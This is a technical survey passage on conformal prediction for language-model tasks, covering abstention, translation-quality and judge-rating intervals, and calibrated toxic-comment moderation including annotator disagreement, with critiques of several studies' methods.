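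How much a filter deletes depends on how well its scores separate true claims from false ones, and separating them is hard without good evidence. *Conformal Prediction for Complex Fact-Checking with Large Language Models* (Nechita, 2026) tested two small open models on sorting more than 10,000 claims into the six truth ratings used by PolitiFact, a fact-checking website. At 90% coverage, the prediction sets typically contained both true and false ratings. The sets were small enough to be useful only when the model could read PolitiFact's own article about the claim. That article explains the verdict, so the task is then closer to reading comprehension than to fact-checking.

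*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) calibrates the distribution from which the LLM's answers are sampled. The aim is to generate suitable answers directly instead of filtering them afterwards.

### Declining to answer

A program can also keep the answer whole and decide only whether to show it. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Gemini Pro, a Google model. The model generates a main answer and ten randomly sampled ones, then counts how many of the ten agree with the main answer. If the count is below the threshold λ, the program outputs "I don't know" instead of the answer.

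The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer or an abstention. Raising λ can only reduce it, so conformal risk control applies. The program picks the smallest λ for which

(wrong answers in the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 15 calibration questions and α = 0.1, no wrong answers are allowed, because even one would give 2/16 = 0.125, which exceeds α. In the tests, the program declined to answer more than half the questions in this setting, but only 11% with 3,200 calibration questions.

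These figures come from puzzles about when someone could have visited a place, to which Gemini often gives long answers. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also tried using the probability of the main answer as the score. With this score, the same 10% limit and 3,200 calibration questions, the program declined 22% of questions and answered 8.4% wrongly, compared with 11% and 6.5% when it counted matching answers. Probability is a poor sign of whether a long answer is correct because it is biased against long sentences. On trivia questions with short answers, the two scores worked about equally well.

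The limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the program declines. With the probability score, 10.8% of the answers given were wrong, slightly above the 10% a user might expect. Limiting the error rate among given answers directly is harder, because it can rise or fall as λ increases.

Checking long answers automatically is also difficult. A common measure of word overlap was wrong about 45 of 100 answers to the puzzles, so Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues had Gemini compare each answer with the correct one and calibrated a threshold for that comparison too. This method was wrong about 4 of 100. They calculated that the true error rate could be up to five percentage points higher than the measured 6.5%, which would put it above 10%. Repeated sampling also cannot reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

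### Sampled text or token probabilities

In the comparison by Ashby and colleagues, methods using only sampled text came closer to their coverage targets and had smaller sets than methods using token probabilities, especially for open-ended answers. They suggest this is because token probabilities are often badly calibrated and depend on how the software splits text into tokens, whereas agreement between samples may reflect meaning more directly.

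They warn that the results they collected from different papers are only a guide, because the papers differ in their data splits, sampling settings, calibration sets and model families. For this comparison they selected methods more strictly, using common datasets and fixed coverage targets as criteria, but this can't remove all the differences.

The coverage result is especially hard to interpret, because on exchangeable data calibration brings coverage to its target even with a bad score. Deviations are more likely to come from a small calibration set or a limit on the number of samples than from the score. Set size is a better indicator of the score's quality, but sampling methods often merge answers with the same meaning, which shrinks the sets whatever the score. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues provide better evidence because they tested both scores with the same model and questions. Sampling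 did better on long answers, with little difference on short ones. It also took more computation, since they had to generate eleven answers per question instead of one and then compare them.

### Intervals for translation quality

Some language models produce a number rather than text. Translation companies, for instance, use programs that predict how highly a person would rate each translation, to help decide which ones a human editor should check. For these models, the prediction set is an interval. The usual nonconformity score is |y − ŷ|, where y is the human rating and ŷ the predicted one, and the interval runs from ŷ − q̂ to ŷ + q̂. If the predicted rating is 70 out of 100 and the cut-off q̂ is 12, the interval runs from 58 to 82.

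Zerva and Martins (2023), in *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation*, found that most existing methods for estimating the uncertainty of predicted translation quality scores were overconfident, so their intervals often missed the human rating. Split conformal prediction corrected the intervals to the desired coverage. A standard version divides the error |y − ŷ| between the human rating and the predicted score by the model's uncertainty estimate, u. The interval is then ŷ ± q̂u, where q̂ is a quantile of these ratios on calibration data, so it is wider when u is larger.

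Coverage was still uneven across language pairs and across levels of translation quality. Suppose that half the translations are into German and half into Estonian, and that a cut-off of 12 covers 97% of the German ratings but only 83% of the Estonian ones. Overall coverage is 90%, but the Estonian intervals miss the rating almost six times as often as the German ones. Separate calibration might lower the German cut-off to 9 and raise the Estonian one to 15. Zerva and Martins calibrated each subgroup on its own data and report that coverage became equal. Grouping by language is easy because the language is known in advance, but the true quality of a new translation isn't, so grouping by quality would have to rely on something observable, such as the predicted rating.

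Giovannotti (2023), in *Evaluating Machine Translation Quality with Conformal Predictive Distributions*, estimates a probability distribution for a translation's quality rating. With 19 calibration translations, a simple version of the method adds each of the 19 prediction errors (true rating minus predicted rating) to the new prediction and sorts the results. These values divide the scale into 20 ranges, and the true rating has a 1/20 probability of falling in each. The 18 ranges between the lowest and highest values therefore form a 90% interval. If four of the values are below 60, the probability of a rating below 60 is between 20% and 25%, which may be more useful to an editor than the interval. On six language pairs, Giovannotti's intervals were narrower than those of a simple baseline and had better coverage. The tests also confirmed that the method works best when the data are exchangeable.

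### Intervals for the ratings of LLM judges

Developers increasingly have LLMs rate texts in place of people. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) builds conformal intervals around such ratings and uses their width to measure uncertainty. On a five-point scale, an interval can easily cover most of the ratings, which makes it uninformative. A predicted rating of 3.6 with a cut-off of 0.9 gives an interval of 2.7 to 4.5, which includes only the whole ratings 3 and 4. With a cut-off of 1.7, the interval includes every rating except 1.

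*Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) combines intervals from several judges. Their overlap would be narrower, but the judges' errors add up, as they do for separate labels. With three judges, a Bonferroni correction for 90% coverage requires about 96.7% coverage from each judge's interval, which widens the intervals and could cancel out the gain.

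## Detecting toxic comments

Toxic-language detection identifies text that is abusive, hateful, threatening or insulting. Websites use it to decide which comments to remove or show to a human moderator. The task usually has two labels, toxic and non-toxic, so the methods for film reviews apply directly, but researchers were slow to try them.

### A gap in the literature

In *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024) listed tasks from the survey by Campos and colleagues, such as paraphrase detection, sentiment analysis and part-of-speech tagging. They said they knew of no conformal work on toxic-language detection, apart from an introductory example in the tutorial by Angelopoulos and Bates. They wrote this in November 2024 and kept it in the August 2025 revision.

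Three searches of the preprint server arXiv found one partial exception. *Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications* (2023) used CivilComments, a large collection of online comments labelled for toxicity and for mentions of gender, race and religion. The method rescales the probabilities from a trained toxicity model, using statistical bounds on fairness between groups to help choose the scaling. It outputs a probability for each comment rather than a prediction set, so the observation still holds for conformal prediction in the narrow sense. The searches could have missed work published elsewhere. The 2026 review by Ashby and colleagues can't rule out such work, because it excludes studies that used only BERT-type models, which are common in toxicity detection.

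Villate-Castillo and colleagues mention an earlier study by Kivlichan and colleagues that used several measures of uncertainty, but not conformal prediction, to decide which comments a moderator should see.

### Limiting false alarms

The tutorial's example treats toxic comments as outliers. The calibration set holds only non-toxic comments, and the nonconformity score is a trained model's toxicity score, between 0 and 1. The program flags a new comment if its score is above the standard conformal cut-off.

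The program flags a new non-toxic comment with probability at most α, by the usual rank argument. Calibration needs no toxic comments, which is convenient because they are rare.

Angelopoulos and Bates applied this to comments in several languages from Wikipedia's discussion pages, using a BERT-based model called Detoxify. With false alarms limited to 10% (α = 10%), the program caught 70% of the toxic comments. It missed a French one that compared another user's speech to a rabbit's fart, and it wrongly flagged an Italian complaint about Wikipedia. The method guarantees only the limit on false alarms, and a worse model would catch fewer toxic comments at the same limit.

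The limit also applies only on average across all non-toxic comments, so the program could flag 5% of them in one language and 25% in another, or flag them more often when they mention a religion. Calibrating each language separately would fix the first problem. The second is the kind of unfairness that the 2023 study on CivilComments tried to limit.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A limit of 10% sounds strict, but harmless comments vastly outnumber toxic ones. In a dataset of about two million comments released by Jigsaw, a Google unit, Villate-Castillo and colleagues report that 92.07% are non-toxic and 7.93% toxic. Suppose the error rates from the tutorial applied to 1,000 comments of which 8% are toxic:

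- Of the 80 toxic comments, the program flags 70%, or 56.
- Of the 920 harmless comments, it flags 10%, or 92.

Only 56 of the 148 flags, or 38%, are correct. If 1% of the comments were toxic, 7 of 106 flags would be correct. If a program then removed every flagged comment, most of the comments it removed would be harmless, even though its guarantee would still hold.

Newer models have the same problem. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested LLMs as moderators on seven safety benchmarks in which half the items were harmful. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini flagged 9.7% of the harmless items and missed 19.4% of the harmful ones. If 8% of items were harmful, 42% of its flags would be correct at these rates. The figure would be 53% for the older gpt-4.1-mini, which flagged fewer items. The benchmarks include deliberately difficult cases, so both models would probably do better on ordinary comments.

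Lowering α reduces the number of false alarms, but the program also catches fewer toxic comments. A more direct approach is to limit the share of flags that are wrong. Ashby and colleagues describe a method for this called conformal selection, which researchers have tested on question answering and radiology reports. The program could apply it to a batch of m comments. It would compute each comment's conformal p-value from the toxicity scores of the harmless calibration comments, sort the p-values, and find the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m. It would then flag the k comments with the smallest p-values, and on average at most a fraction α of the flags would be wrong. With 1,000 comments and α = 0.2, flagging 50 requires that the 50th smallest p-value be at most 0.2 × 50/1,000 = 0.01. This is much stricter than the tutorial's rule, which flags any comment with a p-value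 of 0.1 or less.

### Coverage of toxic comments

Prediction sets have a similar problem, because marginal coverage can be high even when a program makes many errors on a rare class. In the Jigsaw data, 92.07% of the comments are harmless, so a program that covers 97.8% of them and none of the toxic ones has a marginal coverage of 0.9207 × 0.978, or 90%.

For their moderation experiments, Villate-Castillo and colleagues kept only comments with at least ten annotators, which raised the toxic share to 38.5%. At that share, 90% overall coverage requires covering at least 74% of the toxic comments. This makes the problem milder, but the data no longer resemble ordinary website traffic.

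Class-conditional calibration guarantees coverage for toxic and non-toxic comments separately. With two labels, it sets two cut-offs on the toxicity probability. For example, the prediction set might include "toxic" from 0.15 upwards and "non-toxic" up to 0.30. The website would then publish comments below 0.15, which get only the "non-toxic" label, and remove those above 0.30, which get only "toxic". Comments in between get both labels and would go to a moderator, as in the system of Villate-Castillo and colleagues.

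The upper cut-off limits wrongful removals, as in the tutorial, and the lower one limits the toxic comments that get published; the two limits can differ. The table shows what could happen to 1,000 comments, 80 of them toxic, if at most 10% of toxic comments may be published unread. It assumes that 25% of harmless comments score above the lower cut-off, and that the stricter upper cut-off catches 40% of toxic comments instead of 70%.

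| Outcome | Wrongful removals limited to 10% | Wrongful removals limited to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Removed automatically | 56 toxic, 92 harmless | 32 toxic, 9 harmless |
| Sent to a moderator | 16 toxic, 138 harmless | 40 toxic, 221 harmless |
| Published | 8 toxic, 690 harmless | 8 toxic, 690 harmless |

The stricter limit raises the share of automatic removals that are correct from 38% to 78%, but it also raises the number of comments moderators have to read from 154 to 261. Equal limits for both classes would rarely make sense on a website where one class is more than ten times as common as the other.

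Conformal prediction provides a way to choose a classifier's two thresholds so that each error rate stays within its limit. This is useful because the default thresholds of LLMs can be far off. In Hu's tests, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B, another small open model, flagged 10% and missed 54%. Choosing thresholds separately for each model would bring both within the same limits, but a model that separates the classes badly would send more comments to moderators.

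All six general-purpose models that Hu ranked or used to compare model sizes were overconfident. Temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme, reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Scaling would not change these prediction sets, because the comments stay in the same order and the cut-offs move with the scores. Narrowing the review band would require ordering the comments better. Hu also found that having people review the items a model was least confident about lowered the error rate on the rest for every model, though by very different amounts.

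### Separate types of toxicity

A comment can be both an insult and a threat, and a website may want to treat threats differently. *Conformal LLM Multi-label Text Classification with Binary Relevance Approach*, by Viktor Örnbratt and Johan Hallberg Szabadváry (September 2025), calibrates each type of toxicity separately. Örnbratt's master's thesis, *Applying Conformal Prediction for LLM Multi-Label Text Classification* (2025), describes the work in detail.

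The data are 159,571 Wikipedia comments with six possible labels: toxic, severe toxic, obscene, insult, threat and identity hate. Örnbratt added a seventh, "non-toxic", for comments with none of the six. The classifier is BERT, which Örnbratt classes as an LLM. It got every label right on about 92% of comments, compared with about 90% for a program that labels every comment "non-toxic".

For each label, calibration uses only the comments that have that label, and the nonconformity score is one minus the label's probability. If the tolerated error rate ε is 0.05, for example, the prediction set should include "threat" for about 95% of threats. The method doesn't limit how many harmless comments get the label "threat".

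Rare labels have few calibration comments. To account for this, Örnbratt uses a bound that holds for at least 95% of possible calibration sets:

true error rate ≤ ε + √(ln(1/0.05) / 2h)

where h is the number of calibration comments with the label. The second term is an allowance for chance. Örnbratt tried two ways of dividing the data, with 15% or 60% of the comments for calibration:

| Label | Comments, 15% for calibration | Allowance | Comments, 60% for calibration | Allowance |
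|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic | 21,515 | 0.8% | 86,052 | 0.4% |
| Toxic | 2,294 | 2.6% | 9,181 | 1.3% |
| Obscene | 1,263 | 3.4% | 5,140 | 1.7% |
| Insult | 1,200 | 3.5% | 4,740 | 1.8% |
| Severe toxic | 259 | 7.6% | 988 | 3.9% |
| Identity hate | 209 | 8.5% | 830 | 4.2% |
| Threat | 62 | 15.5% | 289 | 7.2% |

The thesis prints the same allowances for both divisions, apparently by mistake. The last column here follows from the formula.

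Örnbratt concludes that a user with 62 calibration threats has to tolerate an error rate of at least 15.5%, which would be hard to justify in moderation. But this minimum comes mostly from the formula, which is a loose bound. If the cut-off is the largest of the 62 scores, coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters 62 and 1, and the error rate exceeds 4.7% for only one calibration set in twenty. The main drawback of such a high cut-off is that "threat" may appear in the prediction sets of many harmless comments.

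Measured coverage stayed close to the chosen level for both divisions. However, Örnbratt counted a comment as covered if its prediction set contained all its true labels, and for about nine comments in ten the only true label is "non-toxic". The result is therefore weak evidence about coverage for threats. The test data contain only about 50 threats, so even measuring their coverage separately would give an imprecise result. The classifier's 99.7% accuracy for the label "threat" is no better evidence, because a program that never predicted a threat would achieve the same accuracy.

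Using more data for calibration left 20% of the comments for training instead of 60%. At ε = 0.01, the resulting model's prediction sets were 0.2 labels larger on average, and some contained all seven labels. Örnbratt considers a well-trained model more important in practice than a large calibration set.

### What an empty set means

Because "non-toxic" is one of the labels, every comment has at least one true label, so an empty set is always an error. It means that the comment looks unusual both for a harmless comment and for every type of toxicity. Without the "non-toxic" label, an empty set would mean only that the program had found nothing wrong with the comment. A set that contains both "non-toxic" and "insult" contradicts itself, which is another sign of doubt.

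Örnbratt suggests sending comments with empty sets to a human moderator. With the better-trained model, empty sets first appeared at ε = 0.05, and at ε = 0.2 both models produced many. But at ε = 0.2, calibration removes the label "non-toxic" from about a fifth of harmless comments, or 18% of all comments. These comments get empty sets unless another label passes its own cut-off, so moderators would spend most of their time on harmless comments that the model scores as slightly unusual. At ε = 0.05, the share is a more manageable 4.5% of all comments.

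### Predicting the verdict of an LLM

The review by Ashby and colleagues includes a study that used toxicity data for a different purpose. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) wanted to save computation when an LLM writes out its reasoning before classifying a text. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that takes the LLM's internal representation of the prompt's last token and predicts the LLM's classification before it writes anything. If the probe is confident enough, the program uses its prediction. Otherwise the LLM reasons as usual.

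They tested this with Llama-3.1-8B on 27 datasets, including two collections of toxic comments from Jigsaw. The probes reduced the cost by 65% on average across the datasets, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.34 percentage points.

The 90% target in this study is for agreement with the LLM's classification, not with human labels. If the LLM misclassifies a friendly joke as an insult, a probe that predicts this mistake counts as correct. Ashok and May also sampled the comments so that half were toxic. A probe that agrees with the LLM on 95% of toxic comments and 85% of harmless ones agrees on 90% of comments in such a sample, but on only 86% when 8% of comments are toxic.

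Ashok and May's guarantee is also weaker than they suggest. They pick the lowest confidence threshold above which at least 90% of the probe's predictions on a validation set match the LLM's, with no margin for sampling error. For this problem, Angelopoulos and Bates use Learn-then-Test and require an upper confidence limit on the error rate to meet the target. If only ten validation comments were above a threshold, a probe with a true agreement rate of 75% would still reach 90% about a quarter of the time. With thousands of comments above the threshold, the difference between the two methods would be small.

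### New slang and deliberate misspellings

All these methods assume that new comments resemble the calibration comments. Örnbratt points out that a neutral phrase can become an insult, and that a rare slur can become common after a political change. Annotators may also change their minds about what counts as toxic. Users also disguise insults, for instance by replacing letters with symbols, and Villate-Castillo and colleagues note that even leading toxicity detectors are poor at recognising this.

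When abusive users disguise insults by changing the spelling, the limit on wrongful removals still holds because it depends only on harmless comments. But the program catches fewer toxic comments, and moderators who monitored only false alarms wouldn't notice. The limit on published toxic comments no longer holds. Suppose the program covers 90% of toxic comments with ordinary spelling but only half of the disguised ones. If a fifth of toxic comments are disguised, coverage of the toxic class falls to 82%.

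Users can also respell a blocked comment and try again. The tutorial's program missed 30% of toxic comments. If each new spelling independently had the same chance of getting through, at least one of five attempts would succeed 83% of the time. Calibration can't account for this unless the calibration comments include repeated attempts.

None of these studies measured how much coverage is lost. Villate-Castillo and colleagues restored disguised swear words to their normal spelling before their experiments, so the problem was no longer in their data. Örnbratt discusses changes in language but drew the calibration and test comments from the same collection. Ashok and May tested their probes on unfamiliar datasets only for multiple-choice questions and sentiment. A first measurement would be fairly easy. The Jigsaw comments date from 2015 to 2017, so one could calibrate on the earlier comments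 and test on the later ones. One could also add misspellings to the toxic test comments.

Örnbratt suggests recalibrating regularly on recent comments. This requires a lot of labelling for rare types of toxicity, since it took about 24,000 labelled comments to obtain the 62 threats used for calibration. The comments also have to be a random sample of everything users write. Using moderators' decisions on the comments they review would take less labelling, but would leave out the disguised insults that the program published without review. The weighting method of Tibshirani and colleagues can't help with a spelling that never occurs in the calibration comments.

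## Toxicity labels on which annotators disagree

Existing guarantees for toxicity detection assume that every comment has one true label. But several people label each comment, and the dataset usually records the label that most of them chose. If six of ten annotators call a sarcastic comment toxic, the dataset lists it as toxic, just like a comment that all ten called toxic.

### What a prediction set can cover

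For such a comment, 90% coverage can refer to the majority vote, to the label of a single annotator, or to the spread of labels:

| Target | Output | Is it right for the 6–4 comment? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | {toxic} | Yes |
| One annotator's label | {toxic} | For six annotators out of ten |
| One annotator's label | {toxic, non-toxic} | For all ten |
| Spread of labels | 40–80% of annotators would call it toxic | Yes, because 60% did |

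Ordinary calibration covers the annotators' majority vote, but coverage of their individual labels can be much lower. Suppose annotators agree unanimously on half of a website's comments and split 6–4 on the other half. A program returns one label per comment, which matches the majority vote on 90% of the comments in each half. On the 6–4 comments, it matches a randomly chosen annotator's label only 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time. Over all comments, it covers 90% of the majority votes but only 74% of individual labels.

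Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, measured this gap for photographs of skin conditions, on which dermatologists often disagree. When they calibrated on votes with a target of 72% coverage, coverage of the experts' own labels fell about 10 percentage points short of the target.

Which target makes sense depends on why annotators disagree. The majority vote is the better guide if the four dissenters were careless, but it hides a difference of opinion if they have a different standard for what counts as toxic. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found evidence for different standards in HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts. Three annotators labeled each post and marked the words that justified their labels. On posts that some called hateful and others merely offensive, 73% of the pairs of annotators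 who chose different labels had marked substantially overlapping words. They had apparently read the same words and judged them by different standards, although three annotators per post are too few to rule out mistakes.

Annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. A BERT classifier trained on majority votes was right on 80% of the unanimous test posts but only 58% of the disputed ones. Its confidence averaged 71% when it misclassified posts on the border between hateful and offensive. Prediction sets calibrated on those votes could therefore easily have high coverage on unanimous posts and low coverage on disputed ones.

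### Calibrating on individual labels

Stutz and colleagues propose a simple change called Monte Carlo conformal prediction. For each calibration comment, the program draws one annotator's label at random and treats it as the true label. If the model gives a 6–4 comment a toxicity probability of 0.85, the comment contributes a score of 0.15 with probability 60% and a score of 0.85 with probability 40%. The high scores raise the cut-off, so more comments get both labels. On the example website, the program would have to return both labels for about three quarters of the 6–4 comments to cover 90% of individual labels.

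If one label is drawn per comment, the usual coverage guarantee of 1 − α holds for the label of a random annotator, but the cut-off varies with which labels are drawn. Drawing ten labels per comment makes the cut-off more stable. However, ten copies of one comment are not exchangeable with a new comment, so the usual proof does not apply. A different proof uses the average of the p-values from each round of draws. Twice an average of p-values is always a valid p-value, which guarantees coverage of at least 1 − 2α, or 80% at α = 0.1. In experiments, coverage stayed close to 1 − α.

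Several methods give a stronger guarantee. Stutz and colleagues use part of the calibration data to learn how the averaged p-values are distributed, which restores the guarantee to just under 1 − α. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) replaces the average with the highest p-value. This restores the full guarantee because the highest p-value is at least as large as any single one, but the prediction sets can only stay the same or grow. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses e-values, a different measure of evidence, whose average remains valid however they depend on one another.

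All these guarantees apply only to people who label as the calibration annotators did. If a website's users judge toxicity differently, coverage of their judgements may be lower.

Researchers have begun to use the method on language tasks. Daheim and Gurevych (*Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, 2026) applied it to LLMs that review scientific papers or tutor pupils in maths, because reviewers often give the same paper different scores and teachers prefer different strategies. They could use it only where a dataset had several labels per example, and they urge researchers to collect more such data.

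Covering the spread of labels is more ambitious. Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, build a region of possible label distributions that contains the annotators' actual distribution with probability at least 1 − α. With two labels, the region contains every share λ of annotators for which

λ · p + (1 − λ) · (1 − p) ≥ τ

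where p is the model's toxicity probability and τ is the calibrated threshold. If p = 0.8 and τ = 0.5, the condition gives λ ≥ 0.5, meaning that at least half the annotators would call the comment toxic. With this score, a region can't have the form "40–80%". Whenever p is above 0.5 and the region isn't empty, it extends to 100%. An interval around a predicted share, calibrated like the intervals for translation quality, can exclude both extremes.

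Having only ten annotators per comment also limits how narrow such an interval can be. If 60% of all possible annotators would call a comment toxic, between four and eight of ten randomly chosen annotators will do so about 90% of the time. Even a model that predicted the 60% exactly would therefore need an interval of 40–80% to cover the share among ten annotators that often.

### Predicting toxicity and disagreement together

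Villate-Castillo and colleagues, who pointed out the lack of conformal work on toxicity, built a moderation system that uses disagreement as a reason for human review. They measure it as

d = 1 − 2 · |ā − 0.5|

where ā is the share of annotators who called the comment toxic. This is twice the share of annotators in the minority, so d is 0 for a unanimous comment, 0.8 for a 6–4 split and 1 for an even one.

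They used only those Jigsaw comments that had at least ten annotators, with 315,685 for training, 33,611 for validation and 38,855 for testing. The model is DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with two outputs:

1. The first output is a toxicity probability, trained on the majority vote. Calibration turns it into a prediction set with a 90% coverage target.
2. The second output is the predicted disagreement, which calibration turns into an interval, also with a 90% target.
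3. A moderator reviews the comment if the set contains both labels, or if the upper end of the interval reaches a threshold γ that the moderators choose. Otherwise the program applies the single label.

To find out whether the second task helps the first, Villate-Castillo and colleagues compared this model with one trained on toxicity alone. They trained the disagreement output in three ways, two of which treat disagreement as a number and one of which sorts it into 20 bins. The table shows coverage of the majority vote, followed by the share of comments with both labels that the model had misclassified:

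| Model | One cut-off | Separate cut-off for each class |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity only | 90.1%, 40.8% | 90.0%, 35.3% |
| With disagreement, cross-entropy loss | 90.0%, 40.8% | 89.9%, 35.3% |
| With disagreement, squared error | 89.8%, 41.1% | 89.9%, 36.4% |
| With disagreement, 20 bins | 89.8%, 42.0% | 89.7%, 36.5% |

A higher share of misclassified comments among those reviewed is better, because moderators then spend less time confirming correct labels. The practical limit is about 50%, since a model with accurate probabilities is wrong at most half the time about the label it rates as more likely. The second task raised the number of errors found per 1,000 reviewed comments from 408 to at most 420, and one of the three versions brought almost no gain. The study does not report how much the results vary between training runs, so part of the difference may be chance. The other benefits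 were also small. The F1 score for toxicity rose from 71.6 to at most 72.5, and the correlation between receiving both labels and the annotators' disagreement rose from 0.277 to at most 0.283.

Separate cut-offs made the reviews less efficient, probably because more comments got both labels, including many that the model had classified correctly. The single labels that remained were more reliable, with an F1 score of about 0.83 instead of 0.81. Villate-Castillo and colleagues report only the overall coverage, which doesn't show whether each class reached 90%.

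Their paper also prints the class-conditional rule with the inequality reversed. It includes a label y if p(y|x) ≤ q̂(y), which would exclude the labels that the model considers most likely. The correct rule is

1 − p(y|x) ≤ q̂(y), or equivalently p(y|x) ≥ 1 − q̂(y)

Coverage near 90% suggests that the program used the correct rule and that the error is only in the text.

The third method, conformal risk control, gave almost the same results as the single cut-off, as it must when each comment has only one true label.

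### How informative the disagreement intervals are

The intervals for disagreement were wide. In the models with both outputs, the narrowest intervals that reached about 90% coverage averaged 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a predicted disagreement of 0.6, such an interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.92, meaning that 14% to 46% of annotators are in the minority. A method designed for the 20 bins gave intervals of 0.52 but covered only 79% of the true values. Other methods reached the target on the same data, so the shortfall probably comes from an implementation error.

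A better model might not narrow the intervals much for comments with only ten annotators. In the earlier example, the number of annotators who call the comment toxic could vary from four to eight by chance alone, so the disagreement could be anything from 0.4 to 1.0.

The simplest intervals are the predicted disagreement plus or minus a fixed q̂, so they all have the same width. The upper end reaches γ exactly when the predicted disagreement is at least γ − q̂. Calibration therefore shifts the threshold for review but doesn't change the ranking of comments.

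The interval does provide a weak guarantee. If a comment's true disagreement is at least γ but its interval ends below γ, the interval has missed the true value, which happens for at most 10% of all comments on average. But if only 20% of comments are that contested, the system could overlook half of them and still meet the guarantee. In the tests, Villate-Castillo and colleagues instead chose thresholds to catch a given share of the contested comments. With the two models that treat disagreement as a number, catching 85% of the contested comments meant also flagging 55–65% of the others, so moderators would have to read most of the comments.

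### From selected comments to a live website

Requiring ten annotators raised the share of toxic comments from 8% to 39% and left mostly contested comments, with disagreement between 0.4 and 0.8. Villate-Castillo and colleagues acknowledge not testing the system on more realistic, unbalanced data.

Overall coverage can rise or fall when the share of toxic comments changes. Suppose the single cut-off covers 80% of toxic comments and 96% of harmless ones, which gives 90% overall in the selected data. If 8% of comments were toxic, overall coverage would rise to about 95%, but one toxic comment in five would still get the wrong label. Separate cut-offs for toxic and harmless comments would keep their guarantees if only the share of toxic comments changed. But ordinary comments are probably also less contested than the selected ones, so a website would have to recalibrate on a random sample of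 its own comments.

The 90% also refers to coverage of the majority vote. When disagreement is between 0.4 and 0.8, 20–40% of the annotators are in the minority, so even a single predicted label that matches the majority vote differs from the labels those annotators gave. The Jigsaw data record the share of annotators who found each comment toxic, so one could instead calibrate on individual annotators' labels, drawn at random.

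The calibration comments probably also determined when training stopped, which violates an assumption of the theorem. Villate-Castillo and colleagues describe them as a combined validation and calibration set, and training continued until the loss stopped improving. The effect should be negligible with more than 33,000 comments and only a few possible stopping points, and coverage on the separate test comments was indeed close to 90%.

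### Differences between groups of annotators

If annotators apply different standards, a model may reflect the judgements of some groups better than others. In *Are you sure?*, Urbinati, Lai and colleagues (2025) examined whether this happens in 11 models that detect hate speech: eight fine-tuned classifiers and three LLMs. They used two datasets that record the annotators' gender and ethnicity: SBIC, which has 44,671 messages with about three annotators each, and CREHate, which has 1,580 messages with about 27 each. They compared four groups of annotators: white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women.

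Their measure uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the model's probabilities and a label. They subtract the majority label's Brier score from the Brier score of each annotator's label. Suppose the majority calls a message hateful and the model gives that label a probability of 0.8. The difference is 0 for an annotator who agrees and 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.6 for one who disagrees. They then calculate the proportions of negative, zero and positive differences for each group of annotators, and measure how far these diverge from the proportions for all annotators.

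The counting removes most of the information about the model's uncertainty, although Urbinati and colleagues present this as a measure of that uncertainty. With two labels, the difference is zero whenever the annotator agrees with the vote. Otherwise, its sign shows only whether the model agreed with the vote or with the annotator. The result therefore mainly reflects how often a group's annotators disagree with the vote. Such disagreement is rare, occurring in 4.9% of labels in SBIC and 9.7% in CREHate.

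On SBIC, the divergence was usually higher for the two non-white groups, and Urbinati and colleagues conclude that the models have hidden biases against non-white people. The results on CREHate only partly support this. Non-white women often had the highest divergence, but non-white men had the lowest for nearly every model. All the divergences were small, at 0.01 or less, and a group that supplies most of the labels will almost automatically resemble the total.

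The study does not calibrate a cut-off or build prediction sets, so its method has no coverage guarantee, although the study describes it as conformal prediction. A conformal test would calibrate prediction sets to 90% coverage and count how often they contain the labels given by each group of annotators. If coverage were, for example, 92% for white men and 83% for non-white women, calibrating separately on each group's labels would correct the difference.

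### Ratings that no annotator gave

*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) continues this work, with largely the same team. In it, four LLMs from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, rate comments on four- or five-point scales. A "ghost prediction" is a rating that none of a comment's human annotators gave it.

How often this happens depends heavily on the number of annotators. The last column below is the rate for a program that picks ratings at random, calculated from the average share of the scale that the annotators used:

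| Dataset | Comments | Annotators per comment | Share of the scale used | Ghost predictions at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes (hate speech) | 627 | 5.5 | 58% | 42% |
| CADE (acceptability) | 2,094 | 5.7 | 51% | 49% |
| Disentangling (offensiveness) | 4,554 | 32.3 | 92% | 8% |
| MHS (violence) | 39,461 | 5.9 | 35% | 65% |

The models made the fewest ghost predictions on Disentangling, as expected from the last column. Lai and colleagues also found that the larger models were less confident than the smaller ones overall, but more confident when they gave a rating that no annotator had given. A moderation system that relied on their confidence would therefore be least likely to send these cases to a person.

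The paper also concludes that the models become more uncertain as annotators disagree more. The evidence is mixed, since the correlations for ghost predictions varied between datasets and were all weak on MHS.

To compare models with people, the study summarised each annotator by the quartiles of the model's misfit scores for that annotator's labels. The "ghost annotator" is the same summary for the model's ghost predictions. For each of ten demographic groups in Disentangling, the study then computed the share of members who were among the 25% of annotators most similar to the model. If the groups did not differ, each share should be about 25%.

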